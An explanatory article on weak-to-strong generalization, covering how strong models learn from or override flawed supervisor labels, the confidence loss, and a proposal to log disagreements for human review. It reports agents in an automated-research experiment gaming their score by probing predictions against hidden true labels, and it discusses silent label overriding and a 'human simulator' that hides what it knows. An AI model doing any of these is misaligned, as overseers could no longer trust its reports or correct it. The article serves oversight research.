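# Flagging disagreement with human labels instead of silently overriding them

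## What can a model do when it disagrees with its supervisor's label?

A label is an answer that a supervisor gives for a case, such as "spam" for an email or "malignant" for a scan. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one. Machine-learning models learn much of their behaviour from labels, and developers use further labels to check what the models have learned.

For a long time developers could presume that the supervisor knew better, so they treated a mismatch between the model's answer and the label as the model's mistake. With capable models, that presumption no longer holds in every field. The system's designer therefore has to decide what the model should do when it disagrees with a label. It can follow the label, silently replace the label with its own answer, decline to answer, or report the disagreement so that a person decides.

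### How models learn from labels

In the simplest kind of training, the model produces an answer for a labelled case, and a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the label. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that difference. Over many cases, the model's answers move closer to the labels. The loss treats every label as correct and includes no way to record the model's disagreement with one.

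Language models go through a longer version of this training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The language model then answered some 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to favour the kinds of answers that scored highly. The contractors' judgements, including their mistakes, therefore affect how the model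 answers prompts that no contractor labelled.

Preference judgements are looser labels. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer in preference data is only better than the alternative it was compared with, and both may be wrong. Labellers often grade their preference on a scale of several steps, but training may reduce the grade to a choice between A and B, which treats slight and strong preferences the same. Labellers also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Some disagreements over preferences are matters of taste and have no right answer, but a diagnosis or a calculation usually has one, so a supervisor can be mistaken about it.

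### Why a supervisor may know less than the model

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

A milder version of what was forecast for superhuman models has already happened in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with the contributor's own solution, and set AI agents to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49. Graders had initially marked several of those 49 wrong because the model's answers differed from the reference solutions. When the graders consulted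 the contributors, the contributors found subtle mistakes in their own work. After they corrected these mistakes, the model's answer proved right in every such case.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines six physics benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with reference answers. Physicists rechecked 308 cases that had been counted as model errors. In 194 the question or the reference answer was at fault, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 were real model errors. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. That selection favors flawed questions, so the figures don't give the error rate of the labels as a whole. In some disputes, the model's answer and the reference answer were equivalent. One grading program gave no credit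 for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution wrote the same quantity as √6P/18.

Even a knowledgeable supervisor can supply a poor label, because expert time is expensive and labels stay fixed while models improve. MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes, used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note and scripts to turn them into a score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark with a newer model and estimated that at least 27% of its 1,047 test labels were wrong or belonged to questions that could not be answered from the note. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken hemoglobin for albumin.

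### The experimental stand-in

It is hard to study such supervision directly. Measuring how well a model does under a supervisor who knows less requires the true answers, and where no human can work these out, experimenters have nothing to measure against. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, got round this by letting a small model play the human. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels for some task, then have it label a fresh set of cases. These are the weak labels, and the small model's accuracy is the weak performance.
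2. Train a much larger model, the strong model or "student", on the weak labels alone. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same large model separately on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling: roughly, what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its teaching.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (ceiling − weak performance)

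Suppose the small model is right on 60% of test cases, the large model trained on true labels on 80%, and the student on 75%. The student has closed 15 of the 20 percentage points between the other two, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the large model trained on true labels. The measure is still in use. For example, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used it to score training methods, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion.

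The forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), which shares the paper's title, explains why a student model can do better than its teacher by comparing it to a student with a textbook full of typos. Someone who knows the language can read past most of the typos because they don't fit any pattern the reader takes seriously. The essay adds that this should stop working when the student is strong enough, because it could learn the errors too, much as schoolchildren learn to guess what the teacher wants to hear.

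Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their set-up may be easier than the real problem. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, which may make human mistakes easy for them to predict and copy, but they have had no comparable training on the mistakes of small models. That writing also contained human-level solutions to many of the test tasks, so the right answers may have been easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down. Another difference matters for disagreements in particular, because the small model labels its cases once and takes no further part, while a person can look something up, ask for a reason and change their mind.

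PGR measures none of this, because it counts only correct answers. A student that agreed with its supervisor on every test case would have the same accuracy as the supervisor and a PGR of 0, so a positive PGR, which Burns and colleagues found in nearly all their settings, implies that the student disagreed with its supervisor on some cases. In the basic experiment, the supervisor gets no report of these disagreements.

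### Copying, overriding, abstaining and flagging

Suppose the label on a single case is "no" and the model's own answer is "yes". The clearest definition of the model's "own answer" is the one it gives without seeing the label, because a model that sees the label may drift towards it. Ye and colleagues hid the original labels from their recomputing model for this reason.

If the model copies the label, it answers "no". The human stays in charge, and any error in the label goes uncorrected. Ye and colleagues measured how much such errors can matter in training. They trained two copies of the same small language model, one on the original MedCalc-Bench labels and one on labels that the newer model had recomputed. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% late in training and the other averaged 51.9%. The 50 cases were chosen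 from those where the two sets of labels disagreed most, so the difference would be smaller on typical cases.

If the model overrides the label silently, it answers "yes" without mentioning the supervisor's "no". Successful students in the experiments above do roughly this, and some training methods deliberately encourage it.

Abstention means giving no answer or, in training, leaving the case out. Ye and colleagues allowed their model to return "N/A" when a note did not support any score. For instance, one question asked for a sodium correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but leaves the case undone. The supervisor also learns very little from a blank, because it may mean that the model found the label wrong or only that it could not work out the answer.

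A flag is more specific because it reports that the model disputes a particular label, with or without reasons. The decision then passes to an arbiter, who may be the original supervisor or someone with more time or knowledge. If the arbiter sides with the model, the flag is upheld. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the newer model flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels as likely errors. In a separate pass, it recomputed the scores from scratch. Physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the original and recomputed labels differed most, without seeing either label. Their answers matched the recomputed label in 37 cases and the original in 10. Both sides of a dispute can be wrong when there are more than two possible answers, and in at least three cases the physicians' answer matched neither label.

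A system can use selective deference, which means following the model on some cases and the human on others. It can also send the remaining cases to an arbiter. How many it can send depends on the review budget, the number of cases that people can examine in a given period.

### Auditing labels and checking decisions

The same responses have different consequences before and after a model is deployed. During training, the dispute is over an entry in a data set. Nobody is waiting for the answer, so an arbiter can review disputed labels in batches. But an uncorrected error spreads, because the model applies what it learned from the bad label to unlabelled cases. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising against flawed reference answers can penalise correct reasoning. The training loss gives the model no way to object, so flagging requires a step outside ordinary training, such as an audit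 that compares the labels with the model's own answers.

When a model is in use, the dispute is about a decision on a live case. For example, a tax official may pass a return as sound while the model marks it for investigation. A particular taxpayer is waiting for the outcome, and either a delay or a mistake can harm them. If the model abstains, the official's decision stands, whereas abstaining in training removes the case from what the model learns. The model may also answer first, with the official checking its answer. Decisions on live cases can still affect training, because they can become labels for the next round.

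### What "silently" adds

When a model silently overrides a label, nobody learns that it rejected the label, so nobody can correct whichever party was wrong. In the physics problems, the graders noticed the mismatches and took them to the experts, who repaired their solutions. If the model's answers had simply gone into the answer key instead, the entries for those problems would also have been right, but the experts would have kept their faulty derivations and perhaps built on them. On the one problem that GPT-6-Astra got wrong, its answer would have gone into the key too and been trusted as much as the others.

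A model can override a label silently without intending to conceal anything. If it has no way to report a disagreement, its overrides are silent by default. The effect is much the same if a log stores both the label and the model's answer but no one reads it.

A simple set of numbers makes the possibilities easier to compare. A supervisor and a model each answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases, with these results:

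| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model right | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Model wrong | 500 | 500 |

Of 10,000 cases, the supervisor labels 8,000 correctly (80%) and the model 9,000 (90%). They disagree on 2,000. Each case has only two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The model is right in 1,500 and the supervisor in 500. If the model silently overrides every label it disputes, it corrects 1,500 labels and introduces 500 new errors, and a reader of the final record cannot tell the corrections from the errors or even see that any labels were changed.

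On the remaining 500 cases, the supervisor and the model give the same wrong answer. These shared errors produce no dispute, so no flag can reveal them, and they would remain even if a flawless arbiter reviewed all 2,000 disputes. The MedCalc-Bench audit had the same limitation. The physicians reviewed cases where the old and new labels differed, so they would not have seen a mistake common to both.

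## Does training on weak labels teach a strong model its supervisor's mistakes?

Training a model on a supervisor's labels can increase the number of errors it shares with the supervisor, because the model can learn the supervisor's mistakes. Flagging disagreements can't reveal these shared errors, since the model gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how much a strong model learns its supervisor's mistakes when trained on weak labels. Their largest student model was GPT-4, which later models have far surpassed, so the exact figures are out of date.

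### How much plain training recovered

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They tried three kinds of task:

- 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions.
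- Chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move.
- Reward modelling, where the model had to predict which chatbot answer a person had preferred. The data came from OpenAI's own work on ChatGPT.

In plain training on the weak labels, the researchers added nothing to encourage disagreement, such as the confidence loss that they tried later.

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student gets larger |
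|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little or no improvement |

The reward modelling result is the most worrying of these, because developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences. Plain training on weak labels doesn't seem to have become much more effective since. Wen and colleagues built new test sets for chat preferences, mathematics and code, and most of their hand-tuned baselines, which included training on weak labels, had a PGR of around 0.2. AI agents that searched for better methods reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, but one of their best methods gave no clear gain when the researchers tried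 it on a production model.

### Signs of imitation

A PGR below 1 could come from the student's own mistakes rather than ones it copied from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer on test cases. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of cases and the student agrees with it on 75%. Even if the student agreed on every case the supervisor got right, that would explain only 60 of the 75 points, so both must have given the same wrong answer on at least 15% of cases.

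A lower rate of agreement would not rule out that the student had learned some of its supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the supervisor and the model agree on 8,000, the same number the supervisor gets right, and they still share 500 errors.

The student can also share the supervisor's errors without copying them, because both may get a hard question wrong. The change in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. The student was most likely learning the supervisor's errors. Hard questions can't explain why its accuracy fell, and neither can ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen many times, because this student had seen each example at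 most once.

The researchers then estimated how much this lowered the PGR. They picked the best moment to stop training by checking the student against true labels. Compared with training to the end, stopping then raised the PGR by 0.15 on the language tasks and by about 0.05 on reward modelling. A real supervisor can't do this, because the true labels aren't available. Choosing the stopping point by the weak labels is possible in practice, but on the language tasks it gave a PGR about 0.1 lower than choosing by the true ones.

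However, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller ones did, and the difference was especially large when the supervisor was wrong. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least from limited data.

The two results are compatible because the fall in accuracy is measured against a student's own earlier best, while the agreement figures compare different students after training. A large student can decline from a high peak in accuracy and still copy fewer of its supervisor's errors than a small one.

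### Random and systematic errors

A strong model is much more likely to copy its supervisor's errors if they follow a pattern. Suppose 100 customer messages ask about login problems, and a careless labeller files a random 20 of them under other topics. Because nothing in the messages distinguishes these 20 from the rest, the prediction that best fits all 100 labels is "login" with a probability of about 80%. A model that learns this still answers "login" every time, but with less confidence.

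Now suppose the labels are still 80% accurate, but the labeller misfiles the 20 messages that mention a password. The model can fit these labels by learning that the word "password" changes the answer, and it will then repeat the mistake on new messages.

Burns and colleagues tested this with simulated errors. They took a mid-sized language model's internal representation of science questions, which is a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. They then trained students on three sets of labels:

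1. With the simple classifier's own labels, the student improved little on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
2. With true labels that the researchers had flipped at random until they were equally inaccurate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
3. With the classifier's labels plus some random flips, the student recovered to about the classifier's accuracy. It had largely removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

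In another test, the researchers put the wrong labels on the longest questions, a pattern that models learn easily. Students picked up these errors much faster than a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

Random errors still reduce accuracy. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, corrupted the training labels of a small model that picks one of several options for a message, such as the department that should handle it. With clean labels, the model was right on 86.9% of test cases. When they changed about 20% of the labels to other options at random, accuracy fell to 83.5%, and at 40% it fell to 78.1%. When they instead changed 20% of the labels from the right option to the one most easily confused with it, accuracy fell to 79.4%, nearly as low as with 40% random errors.

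Each figure comes from one training run on synthetic messages. Khan and Misri also used the test cases to work out which options were easily confused, so they may have overestimated the difference.

In the same experiment, a second language model relabelled the test cases. It chose a different option from the reference in 33 cases, and in 16 of those it chose the easily confused one. This hints that labellers' errors follow patterns, but both labellers were language models, so it is weak evidence about people. Human errors plausibly have patterns too, since a person who lacks some piece of knowledge will tend to go wrong wherever that knowledge matters.

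Models that learn from their own answers show a similar difference. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained a model on problems with increasingly long numbers, using the model's own answers as labels. The model tolerated random labels replacing up to 80% of the data in the last round, but its own mistakes did more harm than random ones at a similar level of accuracy.

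### The human simulator

In the extreme case, a model learns the labeller's whole way of judging, including every systematic error. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates how this could happen with an imagined AI that runs a high-security building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. To predict this well, it has to work out what happens in the room, including whether a thief tampers with the camera. People then train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They label only situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

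Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the simple situations, the two give identical answers, so they get the same training loss. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

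That is the result when the labels contain no mistakes. Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake and so matches the label. The loss penalises the direct translator for giving the right answer.

This would be a serious problem for any scheme that relies on flags. A perfect human simulator would never flag a label, even when the system's own internal predictions contradicted it, so the supervisor would mistake its silence for agreement.

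The SmartVault is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues look for cases in which a training method could fail, regardless of how likely those cases are. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter the training would produce. Most students in the OpenAI experiments did better than their supervisors, so they were not perfect simulators.

In one of those experiments, Burns and colleagues made copying as easy as possible by adding to each question a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the model thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The students had the same underlying knowledge as before, but they lost almost all of their improvement over the supervisor.

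### When students escape their teacher's errors

Theorists have since studied simple mathematical models of a teacher (the weak supervisor) and a student to find out which errors get through. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that can represent only certain patterns. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. If the student finds the closest fit to the labels among the patterns available to it, then with unlimited data its average squared error is:

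student's error = error it would have with true labels + representable part of the teacher's error

The student does not learn the rest of the teacher's error, so equally accurate teachers can produce students with very different accuracy. In one example, the teacher's average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A more flexible student can represent more of the truth but also more of the teacher's mistakes, so greater capability does not guarantee that the student will avoid them.

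A teacher's correct labels can also teach a student clues that the teacher cannot use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) illustrates its theory with pictures of dogs, in which a face is an easy clue and a tail a hard one. The teacher can use only the face. When a picture shows both, the teacher labels it correctly, and the student can learn from it that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognise a dog from the tail alone, where the teacher could only guess. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a related mechanism, in which the student learns easy features from the teacher and draws on its own broader pretraining for the hard ones.

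### The number of weak labels

More weak labels can help the strong model at first, when it has too few to learn much from. They can harm it later, once it has enough to learn to imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes.

Wu and Sahai (2025) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that the early gains can be large. In their mathematical model, the teacher's labels are barely better than guesses and the student can imitate the teacher perfectly, yet the student's accuracy rises from chance to nearly perfect as the number of labels grows. Their proof holds only when the number of labels is not too large, and they expect the student to imitate the teacher once the labels far outnumber the features the student uses.

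A student can outperform its teacher without being a more capable model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student of the same kind, both trained in the same way until they fit their data completely. With a limited number of labels, the student can't reproduce the teacher exactly. It does better than the teacher if it loses mostly the teacher's noise, and worse if it loses mostly useful information. The student does better only within a certain range of label counts, and for some kinds of data this range has a gap in the middle.

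Language models show the same decline when training data is plentiful. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments in which students larger than their teachers trained on 8 to 512 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The students outperformed their teachers only when this data was limited, and with enough of it their performance fell back to the teacher's level.

Training for too long can have a similar effect. In Oh and colleagues' theory, a student with plenty of data can get almost every test case right while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. When the researchers kept training such students to the point of fitting every label, the error rate rose to nearly the teacher's.

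The type of error also affects whether a student can improve on its teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) distinguishes a teacher's variance, which comes from chance differences in its training data, from its bias, which is consistent. If variance dominates and the teacher is not already optimally tuned, a suitable student's error can always fall faster with more data than the teacher's does. If bias dominates, this is possible only in some settings.

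Human labels are expensive, and their scarcity may help keep a strong model from fully imitating its supervisor. But a trained reward model can score any number of answers, so the scarcity of labels does not limit how long a language model can train against it. Burns and colleagues did not include training against a reward model in their experiments.

### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two limits, and both suggest that these results make human supervision look safer than it is. One is that future models may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a smaller model's errors. The test that put the supervisor's answer into the question is an extreme case of this.

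The students may also have seen the answers in pretraining. The researchers checked this with two image models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, a much older image classifier, supplied the weak labels, and the students had PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, at least when the task is to recognise objects in photographs. For a more realistic test of human supervision, the researchers suggested having third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

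## How are models trained to override their supervisor's labels?

Plain training on weak labels moves a model towards its supervisor's wrong answers as well as the correct ones. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss to penalise a model less for rejecting a label. The best-known change is the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues tested alongside plain training. It rewards the model for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the supervisor's.

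### The confidence loss

The usual loss for yes-or-no questions is cross-entropy. If the student gives "yes" a probability p and the target is q, then:

cross-entropy(q, p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

A target of 1 means a firm "yes" and 0 means a firm "no". The loss is lowest when the student's probability, p, equals the target, q, so training moves p towards q. In plain training, the target is the weak label, w.

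The confidence loss adds another target, a, which is the student's own current answer rounded to 1 or 0. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much that answer counts:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy(w, p) + α × cross-entropy(a, p)

Writing this out in full shows that it amounts to a single target. Log p is multiplied by −[(1 − α)w + αa], and log(1 − p) by −[1 − (1 − α)w − αa]. This is the cross-entropy for one blended target:

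blended target = (1 − α) × w + α × a

Training with the confidence loss is therefore the same as replacing each label with a weighted average of the label and the student's own answer.

### One disputed case

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, which rounds to 1, and the weak label is a firm "no", or 0. With α = 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so training slightly lowers the student's probability but its answer stays "yes". With α = 0.25, the target is 0.25, and training changes its answer to "no".

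Once the student's own answer rounds to 0, the target also drops to 0. From then on, both terms of the loss train the student towards a confident "no".

The supervisor's confidence matters too. In the language experiments, the weak labels were probabilities, so a supervisor could lean towards "no" without ruling out "yes". The table gives the blended target for a student that answers "yes":

| α | Label is a firm "no" | Supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance |
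|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (plain training) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.825 |

If 0.5 is the dividing line between "yes" and "no", a weight of 0.5 lets the student keep its answer whenever the supervisor is less than certain. A weight of 0.75 lets it keep its answer even when the supervisor is certain. This arithmetic leaves out the effect of training on other cases, which also changes the student's answer to this one.

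### The threshold and the schedule

Burns and colleagues set the threshold for a "yes" separately for each batch, the group of cases that the model processes together, instead of fixing it at 0.5. They chose it so that exactly half of the answers in the batch counted as "yes", and they had balanced the datasets so that about half of the correct answers were "yes". A probability of 0.8 would count as "no" in a batch where the student gave most cases a higher probability.

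This adjustment made little difference in most settings but a large difference in a few. It requires a good estimate of how common each answer is, and the researchers considered it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

The weight α rose steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The students therefore learned almost entirely from the labels at first. This makes sense, because their own answers aren't useful until they have learned what the task is.

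### How well it worked

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student recovered almost all of the gap.

The confidence loss also made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly because the students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of settings, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched its supervisor. Accuracy also dropped less toward the end of training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training raised the PGR by about 0.15 in plain training, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

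The gains depended on the gap between supervisor and student, and for smaller students the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. It also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels. Other methods gave the best results for chess and reward modelling. In chess, the researchers trained a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before.

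The confidence loss did little to stop students from copying the supervisor's errors when copying was easy. When the question stated the supervisor's answer, students trained with this loss had an average performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. This would matter if human errors are easy for future models to copy.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with an eight-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. OpenAI's figures also show little benefit when the gap between student and supervisor is roughly this large, so the two results are consistent.

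### Reversing the loss

Another approach changes how the loss compares the two sets of probabilities. The standard measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on which set comes first:

forward KL = sum over answers of w × log(w / p)

reverse KL = sum over answers of p × log(p / w)

Here w and p are the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to each answer. Plain training is equivalent to minimising the forward version, which heavily penalises the student for nearly ruling out an answer that has some probability under the supervisor. The student therefore has to give some probability to every such answer. The reverse version mainly penalises the student for favouring answers that have low probability under the supervisor, so a student that cannot match every probability tends to concentrate on the supervisor's most probable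 answers.

The contrast is clearest in reverse cross-entropy, a related loss that leaves out part of the reverse KL formula. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" and "no" 50% each. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the student towards 50%, even if the student knows the answer. Reverse cross-entropy is the same whatever the student answers, so the label has no effect. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show more generally that this loss is less sensitive to a supervisor's uncertainty. They got better results by combining it with ordinary cross-entropy.

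Both reverse losses help a student disregard uncertain labels, but they still pull it towards a firm label that is wrong. In the case above, where the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, either loss would pull it towards a firm "no". The confidence loss can help the student resist firm labels as well as uncertain ones.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) tested the reverse losses on chat preferences, using small models from two families. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student. With Pythia models, reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. The researchers suggest that the Pythia supervisors were less noisy and left less to correct. The confidence loss also worked better when reverse cross-entropy replaced its ordinary term for the weak label.

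Yao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with reverse KL can beat its supervisor by at least the size of the disagreement between the two models. The proof assumes that researchers retrain only the student's last layer and that pretraining has already given the student what it needs to answer correctly. Xu and colleagues drop these assumptions, but their bound includes an extra error term that can cancel the gain. Without such conditions, a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that the student has improved. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL may amplify a supervisor's biases, since it gives more weight to the labels the supervisor is most confident in.

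Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared these losses as baselines for a method of their own. They trained a student of 14 billion parameters under two different supervisors, on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading (CosmosQA). The figures are PGRs:

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL |
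|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Reverse KL beat plain training every time, though sometimes only slightly. The confidence loss gave larger gains on science questions but lowered accuracy on BoolQ with the weaker supervisor. That supervisor was right on 64.9% of cases, compared with 65.9% for the student after plain training and 62.2% for the student trained with the confidence loss. About a third of the student's answers were wrong after plain training, and the confidence loss probably reinforced many of those errors. With the better supervisor, the confidence loss raised accuracy on BoolQ.

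### Anthropic's automated researchers

Since April 2026, the highest published PGRs have come from methods that AI agents designed. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. The main task was to use small open models to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

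Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, with about 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also transferred to other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

Several of the agents' methods look for labels that conflict with the strong model's own answers. Wen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, describe one with a PGR of 0.93. Without using any labels, it searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. When the answer based on this pattern contradicts the weak label, the method gives that example very little weight in training.

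Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, using the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's preference, and how stable that preference is when the question is reworded. It then combines these into a new probability for each answer, trains the student on it, and repeats the process twice. Where the supervisor looks unreliable, the new label follows the strong model.

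Wen and colleagues tried this relabelling method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies were more helpful. The method gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method tested in production as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 seems not to have been tested in production. The researchers think the relabelling failed because the untrained strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had only asked the model to choose immediately between A and B, and letting it reason first might have drawn out more of its knowledge.

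The PGR of 0.97 also depended on help that a real supervisor could not give. The agents didn't have the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR, which is calculated from those labels. Some agents changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. On the coding task, some ran the programs to see which ones worked. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. But even agents that didn't cheat relied on the true labels, through the PGR, to choose between methods. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence, although the researchers allowed some retuning on those tasks.

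### What the confidence loss leaves out

The confidence loss does not depend on whether the student is right. In the disputed case above, the target is 0.75 whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the model was right in 1,500 disputes and wrong in 500. If it were equally confident in all of them, the loss would reinforce the 500 errors as strongly as the 1,500 corrections. The method improves accuracy only if the student's confident answers are right more often than the labels they contradict.

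The loss also handles a difference in values the same way as a difference in knowledge. Suppose the labeller firmly prefers the shorter of two replies, while the model gives the longer one a 0.8 probability of being better. The numbers are the same as before, so with α = 0.75 the model keeps its preference. This may be an improvement if the longer reply corrects a factual error that the labeller missed, but if the labeller simply likes short replies, training has replaced the labeller's taste with the model's.

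Using more labellers doesn't fully solve this. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used several weak models to represent people with different opinions, and trained the student to estimate the range of those opinions. But it kept a version of the confidence loss, which adds the student's own answer to the evidence, so the student's estimate of people's opinions partly reflects its own answer.

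The loss also leaves no record of disagreements, because the training program discards each blended target after using it to adjust the model. The student can switch between agreeing and disagreeing with a label during training, so comparing the final model with the labels would miss any disagreement that had disappeared by then.

### Turning the signal into a list of disputes

The training program could report these disputes because it already has both the weak label and the student's own answer at each step. When the two fall on opposite sides of the dividing line, it could save the case, the label, the student's probability and the stage of training. A person could then review the saved cases, and the developer could correct any labels found to be wrong before training again. The extra computation would be negligible, and the main demand would be on the reviewers' time.

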